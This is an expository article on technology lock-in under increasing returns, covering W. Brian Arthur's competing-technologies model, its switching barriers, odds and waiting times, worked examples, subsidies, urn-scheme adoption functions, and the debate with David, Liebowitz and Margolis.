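# Technology lock-in through positive network feedback: why one winner persists and when a locked-in technology can be displaced

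## What it means for a technology to be locked in

A technology is locked in when every new adopter chooses it over its competitors, and small changes in what the technologies offer would not alter that choice. An adopter is a person or firm that chooses one technology, once, on entering the market. Lock-in can arise where a technology becomes more attractive as more people use it, as happens with telephones, computer software and railway gauges. In such markets an early lead tends to grow, and that lead may be due as much to luck as to merit. Since the early 1980s, economists and economic historians have built a theory around that possibility, asking how one technology comes to take a whole market, whether a better one could have won, and what might displace the winner.

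### Where increasing returns come from

Textbook markets, by contrast, have diminishing returns, which hold back whichever option gets ahead. *Increasing Returns*, the economist W. Brian Arthur's short summary of his theory, uses Norwegian hydroelectricity as the standard example. Norway has a limited number of good dam sites. Once power companies have used them, each further unit of hydroelectricity costs more, so hydroelectricity and petroleum end up sharing the market.

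A technology has increasing returns to adoption when the payoff from choosing it rises with the number of people who have already chosen it. The simplest source of increasing returns is the direct network effect. A network effect is the part of a technology's payoff that comes from other people using it, and it is direct when the users interact with one another. For example, a telephone is useless to its only owner and becomes more useful with each new subscriber. The people already on the network are its installed base.

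Complementary goods produce a network effect indirectly. A smartphone is worth more when it runs many apps, and programmers write apps for the phones most people carry. Owners of the same phone therefore benefit from each other's purchases even if they never communicate.

Learning by using improves the technology itself. Engineers see what fails when a design is in service and improve later versions accordingly. Arthur (1983) noted in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* that supersonic aircraft improved rapidly once actual designs had accumulated flight experience.

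The last source is falling unit cost, which is most extreme in software. The magazine strategy+business reported Arthur's estimate that the programming language Java might have cost its maker, Sun Microsystems, $200 million to $300 million to develop, while each additional copy cost next to nothing. At $250 million, development comes to $250 a copy if a million people adopt the program and $2.50 if a hundred million do.

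The economic historian Douglas Puffert sorts such mechanisms by whether they act on supply or demand. Learning and falling unit costs act on supply, making the product better or cheaper even for buyers who don't care who else has it. Network effects act on demand, because the product's value to a buyer depends partly on other people's choices. Arthur's basic model covers both, since it requires only that the payoff from adopting rise with past adoptions.

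### The island and its four properties

Arthur introduced the consequences with an imaginary island. Cars arrive there all at more or less the same time, no rule says which side of the road to use, and the drivers have no inborn bias towards either. Each driver does better on the side that more of the others have chosen. At first the proportions vary a good deal by chance. Then one side happens to get far enough ahead, other drivers fall in with it, and eventually every car on the island keeps to that side. (Unlike the adopters defined above, these drivers can change their minds from one day to the next. In Arthur's formal model nobody can.)

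Four things about this outcome interested him, and they became the four properties that he attached to choice under increasing returns.

Lock-in can be inefficient, because the technology that wins need not be the better one in the long run. Puffert reproduces an example from Arthur in which all adopters have the same tastes. Technology A gives its first adopter a payoff of 10, which rises by 1 for every ten adoptions. Technology B starts at 4 and rises by 3 for every ten. The first adopter chooses A, which raises A's payoff and leaves B's at 4, so every later adopter also chooses A. After ninety adoptions, A's payoff is 19, but B's would have been 31 if the same ninety people had chosen it. Each adopter chose sensibly, given two of Arthur's assumptions: each payoff depends only on earlier adoptions, and no firm owns B and stands to gain by promoting it.

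The same schedule shows inflexibility. At the start, a subsidy to B would have had to begin at a little over 6 to change the outcome, and it could then have shrunk to nothing over some twenty adopters, by which time B's returns would have matched A's. After ninety adoptions of A, the subsidy must begin above 15 and continue for about fifty adopters, and a subsidy of 5 or even 10 has no effect. Arthur formally defines a market as flexible if an arbitrarily small change in one technology's returns, from any stage onward, can still affect how many people choose it later. A locked-in market fails that test. On the island, a small payment would persuade few drivers to cross to the empty side.

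In that schedule A wins every time, but on the island the winner depends partly on chance. An observer who knew every driver's preferences and options still could not predict which side would win, because the deciding event might be a dog running into the road or the position of a few traffic lights. Arthur called these "historical small events" and defined them as whatever lies outside the observer's knowledge of the situation, a definition that does not require the world to be fundamentally random. He counted a market as predictable if someone could forecast its market shares beforehand with an error that would shrink to zero as adopters accumulated.

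The last property is that small events do not average out. In a long series of coin tosses, an early run of heads matters less and less, and the share of heads moves back towards a half. Arthur borrowed the word "ergodic" from probability theory for markets that behave like this, where two histories with different accidents almost certainly lead to the same market shares. Under increasing returns, the two histories can end with opposite winners. He also concluded from the island example that historians would find it hard to say afterwards exactly what had caused the outcome, and would certainly be wrong to attribute it to the superiority of the winning side.

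Arthur then derived all four properties from a model in which two types of adopter arrive in random order and the difference between the technologies' numbers of adopters follows a random walk. With diminishing returns, the market in the same model is efficient, flexible, predictable and ergodic. Inefficiency is less firmly established than the other three properties, though. With increasing returns, one technology is certain to exclude the other in the model, but the excluded one may or may not have been better.

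### Lock-in, breakout and what lock-in is not

Under the definition at the head of this section, a technology is locked in when all new adopters choose it and would still do so if payoffs shifted a little. If everyone is choosing A this month but a modest price cut for B would win some of them over, the market is not locked in.

Any exit from lock-in is a breakout. If a breakout ends with the rival technology locked in, it is a reversal, which some papers call "lock-out". If it ends with adopters choosing both technologies from then on, it is a return to balance. If the island's government moved every car to the other side of the road overnight, that would be a reversal. A return to balance makes no sense for roads, but it does for freight, where a country might well want both trucks and trains to survive. Arthur doubted that subsidising the technology that had fallen behind would restore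 balance. He argued that a small subsidy would not re-establish it and a large one would swing the whole market and drive out the former leader, so the policy stood on "a razor-edge". On this view, a push strong enough to end lock-in will usually cause a reversal.

A technology is locked in when buyers choose it largely because other buyers have. A technology can also dominate without being locked in. A kettle that boils faster than its competitors may take nine-tenths of all sales, but each buyer would have chosen it even if no one else owned one, and buyers will drift away when a rival catches up. The two cases are hard to tell apart from outside, because a technology that improves with use will look superior once it has won. Arthur thought this might be true of the petrol engine's victory over steam in cars. Conventions are clearer examples, since quality hardly matters to them. Some early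 clocks, including the one Uccello made for Florence cathedral in the fifteenth century, had hands that ran anticlockwise. Such clocks disappeared after about 1550, though it would be hard to argue that clockwise hands tell the time any better.

In business, "lock-in" often refers instead to a customer that has spent so much on one vendor's equipment that leaving would cost too much. Puffert calls the persistence of old equipment for this reason the most trivial form of path dependence, the general term for outcomes that depend on earlier outcomes as well as on present conditions. It lasts only as long as the equipment does. Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, has lasted far longer. The British engineer George Stephenson carried over a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches from the coal tramways he knew near Newcastle, and more than half of the world's railway routes now have it, although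 most engineers have favoured something broader. None of the gauge-specific equipment of the early nineteenth century is still in use, but the gauge survives because each new line needs to connect with its neighbours. A market is locked in if even a newcomer with no old equipment or contracts has good reason to follow the majority, whether or not a vendor is involved.

Writers also disagree about whether lock-in implies a bad outcome. For Arthur and the economic historian Paul David, lock-in was a stable state that might or might not be bad. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the theory's most persistent critics, define it differently, and some of the literature uses the word only when the market has settled on something worse than an available alternative. Lock-in may be rare in this narrower sense, but that would not contradict Arthur's claim that markets get stuck.

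### Where the idea came from

In his *Principles of Economics* (1890), Alfred Marshall considered several firms competing for an industry, each with costs that fall as it grows. He saw that the firm that "first gets a good start" would take the whole industry, but his theory could not determine which firm that would be.

Arrow (1994), in *Foreword by Kenneth J. Arrow to Arthur's book*, compared the study of increasing returns to an underground river that surfaces every few decades. Adam Smith put increasing returns at the front of *The Wealth of Nations*, but the English economists after him dropped them because they fitted badly with perfect competition. Arthur (1994), in *Increasing Returns and Path Dependence in the Economy*, recalled that the obstacle was indeterminacy. By the early 1970s, economists broadly agreed that a properly specified problem should have one equilibrium, and they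 did not accept "several equilibria are possible" as an answer. Arthur took up the subject in 1979. His solution was to treat the market as a process with small random events and follow how one of the possible outcomes came about. He wrote this up in the summer of 1983 as a working paper at an international research institute near Vienna.

How much of Arthur's work on increasing returns was new is disputed. Paul Krugman lists the earlier work in *An Increasing Returns Chronology*. Avinash Dixit and Joseph Stiglitz published their model of competition under increasing returns in 1977, Krugman applied the idea to international trade in 1979, and Michael Spence showed in 1981 how learning lets a few firms dominate an industry. In Krugman's account, Arthur was still thinking about the subject during these years. The dates count against any claim that Arthur brought increasing returns into economics,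 but not against the narrower claim of his 1983 paper, which concerned dynamics, specifically how chance determines the winner. The paper's first footnote calls the literature on the statics of increasing returns "vigorous" and lists Krugman and Spence among its contributors. Arrow also thought the work was distinctive for its treatment of dynamics and randomness.

The *American Economic Review* rejected the paper twice, the second time under a new editor, and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* rejected it in between. Arthur then submitted it to the *Economic Journal*. He had kept the mathematics simple so that undergraduates could follow it, which he later called a crucial mistake because the paper could not pass as a technical achievement and solved no problem that the profession already recognised. Some of the resistance was to its conclusion. According to IIASA, the institute that had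 issued the working paper, a Harvard economist told him that if he was right, capitalism could not work.

Meanwhile David had made the idea famous. He and Arthur had been discussing it at Stanford, where David raised the standard objection that if a better alternative existed, people would be using it. He then looked into the history of typewriters. According to Guinnane and Wright (2023), in *Paul Allen David*, the result was his contribution to a session that W. N. Parker organised at the American Economic Association's 1984 meetings to make the case for economic history. It was published the following May as a six-page article. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, attributed the survival of the standard keyboard to three conditions, though others have since disputed this explanation. Typists' skills and machines had to match, the whole system became cheaper to use as one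 layout spread, and retraining typists was expensive, whereas manufacturers could easily change their keys. Together, he argued, these conditions caused the layout to become "locked in". David credited Arthur's 1983 model with showing how strongly early accidents can affect the outcome, and cautioned that one story could not establish how much of the economy works this way.

The *Economic Journal* published Arthur's paper in 1989, after a second appeal and, by IIASA's count, fourteen rewrites. By then many economists assumed he had formalised David's ideas. In his 1983 working paper, Arthur had guessed that adopters' expectations about which technology would prevail might be self-fulfilling and make the market even less stable. The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), showed that even rational expectations about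 later adopters' choices can make lock-in worse.

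## How random arrivals and increasing returns produce one winner

In Arthur's model, many people own a type of equipment that is going out of use, and two newer technologies, A and B, could replace it. Each owner keeps the old equipment until it fails and must then replace it immediately. The owner chooses whichever technology offers the higher return at that time and keeps it permanently.

The adopters are of two types, in equal numbers. R-types have a natural preference for A, meaning that they would choose it if nobody else had chosen anything. S-types have a natural preference for B. Each adopter also gains something from every person who has already chosen the same technology. With n_A earlier adopters of A and n_B earlier adopters of B, the payoffs are:

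| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| S-type | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

Here a_R is greater than b_R, and b_S is greater than a_S. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds r to its value for an R-type and s to its value for an S-type, whichever technology it is. Increasing returns mean that r and s are both positive.

The uncertainty comes from the order of arrival. Arthur imagined an observer who knows the whole table and the number of adopters of each type, but not when each owner's equipment will fail. To this observer, each place in the queue is equally likely to be held by an R or an S. The failure dates are the model's "historical small events", and they are unrelated to the merits of A or B.

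The next adopter's choice depends only on the lead, d, which is n_A minus n_B. As long as both types follow their natural preferences, each R-type raises d by one and each S-type lowers it by one. The lead therefore follows a random walk, like the winnings of a gambler who bets one dollar on each toss of a fair coin.

### The two barriers

Suppose A has drawn ahead. S-types still gain b_S − a_S from their natural preference if they choose B, but they lose s·d by joining the smaller network. They go over to A when s·d is larger than b_S − a_S, that is, when

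d > (b_S − a_S)/s.

By the same reasoning, R-types give up A for B when B is far enough ahead:

−d > (a_R − b_R)/r.

These are the switching barriers. They lie far from zero when natural preferences are strong and close to zero when network effects are strong. Tomohara (2006), in *Which Product Will Survive To Be Standard?*, describes such a switch, in which people who prefer a Macintosh buy a Windows computer because so many more people use Windows.

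Once d has passed the S-types' barrier, R-types choose A because they like it and S-types choose it because others have. Every arrival then adds one to A's lead, so d cannot come back. Roedenbeck and Nothnagel (2008), in *Rethinking Lock-in and Locking*, simulated the walk twenty times, with 500 adopters in each run and barriers at a lead of 30 for either technology. Three runs crossed a barrier, one towards A and two towards B, and from then on d moved in a straight line. In theory, about seven of the twenty runs should have crossed, so lock-in was less frequent here than expected.

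With an unlimited stream of adopters, the market reaches a barrier with probability one. If the barriers are 60 away, a run of 121 R-types would carry d over the S-types' barrier from anywhere in between. Such a run is extremely unlikely in any one stretch of 121 arrivals, but its chance is the same in every stretch, and there are infinitely many stretches. Some orders of arrival, such as S and R alternating forever, would keep the market open, but Arthur pointed out that these orders together have probability zero.

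### The odds and the waiting time

Write H_S for the distance to the S-types' barrier, (b_S − a_S)/s, and H_R for the distance to the R-types' barrier, (a_R − b_R)/r. Because the coin is fair, the expected value of d stays at zero throughout, including at the moment of lock-in. At that moment d equals H_S if A has won, which happens with some probability p, and −H_R if B has won. So p·H_S = (1 − p)·H_R, which gives

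p = H_R/(H_R + H_S) = s(a_R − b_R)/[s(a_R − b_R) + r(b_S − a_S)].

A's chance of winning therefore depends on how reluctant its natural supporters are to leave it, compared with B's. If the two barriers are equally distant and R-types then come to value the number of other adopters half as much, their barrier moves twice as far away and A wins two times in three. Doubling both r and s halves both distances and leaves p unchanged.

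The same argument works from any later position. If A leads by d and the market is still open, A's chance is (H_R + d)/(H_R + H_S). (An online appendix, *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, derives the barriers correctly but swaps A's and B's chances for the case of equal arrivals. A's chance must rise as d approaches the S-types' barrier.) Because the formula is linear in d, one adopter who takes A instead of B raises the lead by two and adds the same amount to A's chance at the tenth arrival as at the three-thousandth, provided the market is still open. In this model, early accidents matter more only because a later one may come after the market has closed.

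The average number of adopters before lock-in can be calculated from the square of the lead, d². Each new adopter changes d² to either (d + 1)² or (d − 1)², which average d² + 1. The expected square therefore grows by one with every adopter, so the expected number of adopters before lock-in equals the expected value of d² at lock-in. That value is p·H_S² + (1 − p)·H_R², which simplifies to H_S × H_R, the product of the two barrier distances.

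### A worked example

Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar (1998), in *Competing Technologies*, put numbers into the model. Before any network effect, R-types get 0.8 from A and 0.2 from B, and S-types get 0.2 from A and 0.8 from B. Both r and s are 0.01. A natural preference is worth 0.6 and each unit of lead is worth 0.01, so a lead of 60 cancels the preference. The barriers lie 60 on either side of zero, each technology wins half the time, and the average wait is 60 × 60 = 3,600 adopters. (Strictly, the lead must exceed 60. If S-types who are exactly indifferent stay with B, lock-in comes at 61 and the average is 3,721.)

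If a market locks in to A when A leads by 60 after 3,600 adoptions, A has 1,830 users and B has 1,770, a split of 51 to 49. Someone who saw only the market shares could not tell that A had already won. After another 3,600 adopters, all of whom choose A, the split is 75 to 25.

Lock-in is also weak when it begins. At a lead of 61, S-types gain only 0.01 by choosing A, and a tiny discount on B would win them back. A thousand adopters later, their gain is about 10. The market therefore crosses the barrier a little before it reaches lock-in in the full sense, where small changes in payoffs no longer alter anyone's choice.

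Individual markets can lock in long before or long after the 3,600th adopter. Physicists face the same problem with a particle that drifts at random between two absorbing walls, and *From single-particle stochastic kinetics to macroscopic reaction rates* (2020) gives the exact series for the chance that the particle is still moving at a given time. With both barriers at distance H, the share of markets still open after a large number n of adopters is close to

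(4/π) × e^(−π²n/8H²).

The next table applies the series to the example, and to a version in which r and s are half as large.

| Adopters so far | Locked in, r = s = 0.01 (barriers at 60) | Locked in, r = s = 0.005 (barriers at 120) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 77% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 46% |
| 20,000 | 99.9% | 77% |

In the baseline case, half of all markets lock in within about 2,700 adopters, but a minority take much longer, which raises the average to 3,600. Halving the network effects doubles the distance to each barrier. The average number of adopters before lock-in is the product of the two distances, so it quadruples to 14,400.

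Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar's simulations are consistent with this. They ran the baseline ten times with 10,000 adopters and reported lock-in in every case, though they added that it need not occur before a run ends. The table implies about a two-in-three chance that all ten runs would lock in by the ten-thousandth adopter. When they halved r and s, lock-in often did not occur within 10,000 adopters. The market still worked the same way, so those runs would also have locked in if more adopters had kept coming.

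The even odds in the example depend on a very close balance between the types. If R-types make up 51 of every hundred arrivals instead of 50, the formula for a loaded coin, which *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* also gives, puts A's chance of winning at about 92%. With the barriers at 120 it is about 99%, because a small bias has more time to accumulate over a longer walk. Arthur correctly noted that unequal numbers make the walk drift but leave the qualitative results intact, since one technology still excludes the other and the less popular one can still win. But chance matters much less. It decides the winner only when support for the two technologies is nearly equal or network effects are strong enough to end the contest early.

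A subsidy also changes the odds, but by moving the barriers. If a government pays 0.1 to everyone who adopts A, the S-types' barrier moves in to 50, the R-types' barrier moves out to 70, and A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 58%. Tomohara, who works through a subsidy to A combined with a tax on B, goes too far in concluding that the government can delay lock-in to the inferior technology but not alter the result. Both barriers remain, as Tomohara argues, but the chance of reaching one before the other has changed. A subsidy to A of more than 0.6 from the first day guarantees that A wins, because S-types then choose A even when no one else has.

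Arthur advised tilting the process at the outset, or when it is already close to locking in the preferred choice. In the example, the subsidy needed to make S-types choose A depends on A's lead. When A leads by 50, S-types prefer B by only 0.1, so a subsidy slightly above 0.1 is enough, and it can be phased out over about 10 adopters. If the two are tied, the subsidy must begin above 0.6 and last for about 60 adopters. If B leads by 50, it must begin above 1.1 and last for about 110.

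### The same market without increasing returns

If r and s are both zero, the model has constant returns. R-types always choose A, S-types always choose B, and there are no barriers. The lead still fluctuates, but its typical size grows only in proportion to the square root of the number of adopters. After 10,000 arrivals, a typical lead is about 100, which puts A's share about 0.5 percentage points from 50%. After a million, it is about 1,000, which puts the share about 0.05 points from 50%. In the long run the market splits evenly, whatever the order of arrival.

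If r and s are negative, the model has diminishing returns, and the barriers reflect the walk instead of absorbing it. With r = s = −0.01 and the same preferences as before, R-types start choosing B once A is more than 60 adopters ahead, because A's popularity has lowered its payoff too far. S-types likewise start choosing A once B is more than 60 ahead. Beyond either barrier, both types choose the technology that is behind, which pushes d back. After 10,000 adopters, A's share cannot be more than about a third of a percentage point away from 50%.

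Arthur compared the three regimes on the four properties that the island of drivers illustrated. A "yes" means the property always holds in that regime.

| Returns | Behaviour of the lead | Efficient | Flexible | Predictable | Ergodic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Wanders freely | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Diminishing | Stays between two barriers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Increasing | Ends at one of two barriers | No | No | No | No |

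Constant returns get a "no" on Arthur's test of flexibility because a very small subsidy cannot close the gap between an adopter's natural payoffs from the two technologies, so it changes no one's choice. The market is still not locked in, because people go on choosing both technologies. Under diminishing returns, a small subsidy shifts a barrier, and because the walk keeps returning to the barriers, some later adopters will choose differently. The long-run split is still even, so the subsidy changes the number of adopters of each technology but not the market shares.

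Under increasing returns, the observer can predict that one technology will take the whole market and can calculate each one's odds of winning. But A's final share will be either 0% or 100%, so any single forecast of that share will be off by at least 50 percentage points in one of the two cases. In the other regimes, a forecast of 50% becomes steadily more accurate as adopters accumulate.

### How the worse technology can win

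A bad outcome can occur even without random arrivals. In Arthur's schedule for adopters with identical tastes, described earlier, A always wins, although B would give higher payoffs in the long run. The table shows the payoff to the next adopter and the total payoff to all adopters so far if they had all chosen the same technology.

| Earlier adopters | Next payoff, all on A | Next payoff, all on B | Total so far, all on A | Total so far, all on B |
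|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 | 344 | 251 |
| 60 | 16 | 22 | 777 | 771 |
| 90 | 19 | 31 | 1,301 | 1,562 |

Liebowitz and Margolis point out in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that the market size at which choosing A becomes a mistake depends on how one reads the payoffs. If everyone's payoff keeps rising as others join, as it would with a telephone network, B is the better choice for any market of more than thirty adopters. If each adopter's payoff is fixed at adoption, as Arthur intended, early adopters of B get less than they would have from A, and the gains of later adopters take longer to make up for that loss. Liebowitz and Margolis put the turning point at fifty adoptions, but adding up the payoffs adopter by adopter puts it nearer sixty.

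Liebowitz and Margolis raised a further objection in their encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* (1998). Lock-in of this kind requires the technology that is worse at low levels of use to improve faster as use grows. They doubted that this is common, because a network effect would probably be about as strong for one standard as for its rival. Arthur had allowed for this point, since in his account the outcome with identical adopters is efficient when the returns to both technologies rise at the same rate. Still, the objection limits how much one can conclude from the schedule.

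It is weaker when adopters differ. Suppose r and s are both 0.01, so the technologies improve at the same rate, but R-types prefer A by only 0.2 while S-types prefer B by 0.6. B is the better standard for adopters as a whole, because S-types lose more under A than R-types lose under B. The R-types' barrier is now a lead of 20 for B, and the S-types' barrier is a lead of 60 for A, so A still wins with probability 20/80, or one time in four.

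In this example, choosing the worse standard loses 0.4 for each pair of adopters, one of each type, and that loss stays constant as the market grows. By the ten-thousandth adoption, the network effect is worth close to 100 to each newcomer, so the loss is small by comparison. In the schedule for identical adopters, the gap between B's payoff and A's is 12 after ninety adoptions and grows by 2 with every ten more. Chance and mixed tastes are therefore enough to produce a somewhat worse winner, but the loss per adopter grows with the market only if the technologies would have improved at different rates.

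### What the model takes for granted

Arthur assumes that each adopter chooses once and never switches. The design of the technology they buy is fixed at purchase, so earlier buyers do not benefit from later improvements or from later growth of the network. Adopters know everything about the technologies as they are when they choose, and they do not need to consider what later adopters will do, because later choices do not affect their payoffs.

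Arthur's model also assumes that adopters cannot wait, because their old equipment fails on a given day and they must then choose. Liebowitz and Margolis noticed that, with payoffs like those in the schedule, every adopter would otherwise do better by letting others go first. The assumption is reasonable for replacing a broken machine, but less so for a purchase that people can postpone, such as a first video recorder.

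The model also assumes that nobody owns A or B, so no firm can cut its price early to profit later. Critics have focused on this assumption and on the lack of foresight, and relaxing either can change who wins. Another assumption is that the supply of adopters is unlimited. Arthur acknowledged that with a finite number, the probability of lock-in falls somewhat below one. In the worked example with halved network effects, it falls to less than half at 10,000 adopters. Applying the model to an actual market therefore requires knowing how many adopters the market will have and how that number compares with the product of the barrier distances.

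The main result survives many changes to the model's details. There can be more than two technologies. The payoff from one technology can depend partly on how many people use the other, as long as switching barriers still appear. Payoffs need not be linear, provided that each type always switches at the same lead, regardless of the total number of adopters. Arthur noted that a standard learning curve meets this condition. Roedenbeck and Nothnagel add that one technology may enter the market later than the other. Lock-in still happens eventually in that case, but a head start affects the odds. In the worked example, thirty adopters of A before B appears would raise A's chance from 50% to 75%.

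The result holds only if the lead needed to make people switch stays within reach. Arthur assumed that payoffs keep rising as long as people keep adopting. If learning runs out and payoffs level off, the lead needed may grow faster than the actual lead is likely to, and then both technologies can survive.

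## When increasing returns leave room for two technologies

Increasing returns do not guarantee a single winner, because the lead a technology needs to make people switch to it can grow too fast for the random walk in adoptions to reach.

### Returns that level off or grow too slowly

Arthur made this point himself about where industries locate. *Silicon Valley Locational Clusters* (Arthur, 1989) models firms that enter in random order and choose a region partly for its own merits and partly for the other firms already there. If the attraction of other firms grows without limit, one region ends up with the whole industry. If the attraction has an upper limit, some orders of entry still produce a single dominant region, but others leave the regions sharing the industry as they would if firms did not attract one another.

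In the previous section's worked example, each user of a technology adds 0.01 to its payoff, and a natural preference is worth 0.6. Suppose that a network stops becoming more useful once it has 1,000 users. Once both technologies have 940 users, the larger network can be worth at most 0.6 more than the smaller one, which is not enough to outweigh anyone's natural preference. Lock-in therefore has to happen within roughly the first 1,900 adopters. About a third of markets lock in by then, and the others split evenly in the long run, as they would under constant returns. If the limit were 10,000 users, nearly every market would lock in before reaching it, and if the limit were 60, no market would lock in.

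Returns can also grow without limit but too slowly to guarantee lock-in. Suppose the benefit from a network of m users rises with the square root of m, or another power below one. An extra user then adds less to a large network than to a small one, so the same lead gives a smaller advantage as both networks grow, and the lead needed for switching rises. The walk typically strays from zero by a distance proportional to the square root of the number of adopters, n. It is certain to cross barriers eventually if they widen no faster than that. If they widen as any higher power of n, there is some chance that it never crosses them.

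| Network benefit from m users grows like | Lead needed after n adopters grows like | Lock-in certain? |
|---|---|---|
| m (Arthur's basic model) | Constant | Yes |
| Square root of m | Square root of n | Yes |
| Cube root of m | n to the power 2/3 | No |
| Logarithm of m | n | No |

The clearest case is a benefit equal to the natural logarithm of the number of users. If a natural preference is again worth 0.6, people who prefer B switch to A when A has 1.82 times as many users, a market share of about 65%, whatever the size of the market. An early run of luck will lock in a few percent of markets if each technology starts with ten users, but practically none if each starts with a hundred.

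### The adoption function

With logarithmic benefits, A's market share is the only part of the market's history that affects an adopter's choice. Arthur developed a general method for such cases in the early 1980s with two mathematicians, Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski. They modeled the market as an urn of unlimited capacity. Each adoption of A adds a white ball and each adoption of B adds a black one, and the chance that the next ball is white depends on the proportion of white balls already in the urn. The adoption function, f(x), is the probability that the next adopter chooses A when A's share is x.

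If A has share x after n adoptions, the next adoption changes that share on average by

(f(x) − x)/(n + 1).

When f is plotted against A's share, that share tends to rise where the curve lies above the diagonal and to fall where it lies below. Where the curve meets the diagonal, A wins new adopters in the same proportion as its current share, so the share has no tendency to move.

Each new adopter moves the share less as the market grows, by up to one percentage point in a market of 100 but by no more than a hundredth of a point in a market of 10,000. The steady pull still adds up, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the share can't settle at a point where the curve is off the diagonal. The accidents largely cancel, and after n adoptions all the later ones together will typically move the share by no more than about 1/(2√n), or half a percentage point after 10,000.

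Whether the share can settle at a crossing depends on the direction in which the curve crosses the diagonal. If the curve passes from above to below, a share that has drifted too high will fall and one that has drifted too low will rise, so the crossing is stable. If it passes from below to above, any small deviation grows, so the crossing is unstable. Dosi, Ermoliev and Kaniovski (1994), in *Generalized Urn Schemes and Technological Dynamics*, set out theorems showing that the share can settle only at crossings and has a positive chance of settling at a stable one if it starts nearby. Where the function is continuous, the share has no chance of settling at an unstable crossing between zero and one, because random variation continues while people are choosing both technologies and eventually pushes the share away.

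The Pólya urn, the classic model of reinforcement, is a borderline case. Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour, so f(x) = x and the whole curve lies on the diagonal. The share of white balls settles at a value that can be anywhere between zero and one. Castaldi and Dosi state this in the main text of *The Grip of History and the Scope for Novelty*, but their appendix wrongly states that this urn always ends with a single colour.

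Small departures from that rule change the result. Dosi and colleagues consider buyers who can't judge the technologies themselves and so ask a few existing users. If each buyer asks one user and copies that user 99 times in 100, doing the opposite the other time, the curve is slightly flatter than the diagonal and crosses it only at one half, so the market must end evenly split. If each buyer asks three users and always follows the majority, the only stable crossings are at zero and one, and one technology takes the whole market. If buyers ask three users but follow the majority only nine times in ten, the market settles at about 85 to 15 in favour of one technology or the other. If they follow it less than five times in six, the market again ends evenly split.

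Buyers may also want more evidence for one technology than for the other. *The Method of Generalized Urn Scheme* (Dosi and Kaniovski, 1993) includes this possibility among its examples. If people ask five users and take A only if at least four of them have it, the unstable crossing lies at a share of 87%. With 80% of the market, A would win only about 74% of new adopters, and over time its share would be more likely to dwindle away than to grow. A large majority therefore does not show that a technology is winning unless one also knows how new adopters are choosing.

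### A worked example with shares

A convenient adoption function for people of varied tastes is

f(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−k(2x − 1))).

Suppose that adopters' natural preferences follow a bell-shaped curve centred on indifference, and that each adopter compares the two technologies' shares. The ratio k is the advantage of a technology that everyone uses over one that nobody uses, divided by the spread of natural preferences. This ratio is large when network effects are strong or tastes are similar.

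| A's present share | Chance that the next adopter chooses A, k = 1 | Chance that the next adopter chooses A, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 55% | 65% |
| 70% | 60% | 77% |
| 80% | 65% | 86% |
| 90% | 69% | 92% |
| 95% | 71% | 94% |

When k is 1, a technology with more than half the market attracts a smaller share of new adopters than it already holds. Increasing returns still give it an advantage with each new adopter, but one too small to sustain its lead, so the market drifts back to 50/50. When k is 3, a technology with 60% of the market attracts 65% of new adopters and its share grows, while one with 95% attracts 94% and its share falls. The curve crosses the diagonal at about 7%, 50% and 93%. The middle crossing is now unstable, so the market settles near 93/7 or 7/93, depending on early accidents.

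The even split is stable as long as the slope of the curve there, k/2, is below one, so the change comes at k = 2. Just above that value, the two new resting places lie close to one half, and they move apart as k rises. At k = 2.5 they are at about 85% and 15%, and at k = 5 the leader has over 99%.

A market split 93/7 is not locked in as defined at the start, since one newcomer in fourteen still likes the minority technology enough to choose it despite its small network. Small price changes would also shift the shares slightly. But the leader's position is stable, and the other technology could as easily have become the leader by chance, so the outcome has most of the features of lock-in that interested Arthur.

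In this example, the network benefit depends on share, whereas in Arthur's model it depends on head-count. A lead of 60 adopters is a share of 80% in a market of 100 and a share of 50.3% in a market of 10,000. Both leads have the same effect on the next adopter in Arthur's model, but here the lead in the larger market has almost no effect. Replacing shares with head-counts makes k grow with the market. If each user adds 0.01 to the payoff and the spread of preferences is 0.6, k equals n/60, where n is the number of adopters. It reaches 2 at the 120th adopter and keeps rising, so the even split becomes unstable and the leader's share eventually approaches 100%. When benefits depend on share, k stays fixed however many people adopt, so a market that starts with a k of 1 stays shared.

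Whether total purchases or market share matters depends on where the benefit comes from. Learning and the spreading of development costs depend on how many units people have bought. Market share matters to an adopter who expects to meet users of both technologies at random and wants to be compatible with as many of them as possible.

### Returns against variety

In *Competing Technologies, International Diffusion and the Rate of Convergence*, Bassanini and Dosi (1998) used a simple counterexample to show that unbounded increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for monopoly. They said that many economists had misread Arthur as showing that unbounded returns lead to monopoly. In a later version, *Competing Technologies, Technological Monopolies and the Rate of Convergence*, they concluded that the long-run outcome depends on how strong increasing returns are relative to the variety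 among adopters.

Lock-in does not require unbounded returns when adopters have identical tastes, because even a small advantage is enough to make them all choose the same technology. Suppose that all adopters are indifferent between A and B at first, and that each network improves slightly with each of its first ten users and then stops improving. The first adopter chooses at random, and everyone afterwards makes the same choice because that network is now slightly better.

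To see why unbounded returns aren't sufficient, combine logarithmic benefits with the bell-shaped spread of tastes. The adoption function becomes

f(x) = x^g/(x^g + (1 − x)^g),

where g is the strength of the logarithmic benefit divided by the spread of tastes. Whatever the value of g, the benefit grows without limit as a network grows. But if g is 0.8, a share of 60% attracts 58% of new adopters and the market returns to an even split. If g is 1.2, the same share attracts 62%, and one technology goes on to take the market. The same technologies could therefore share a population with varied tastes and monopolise a more uniform one.

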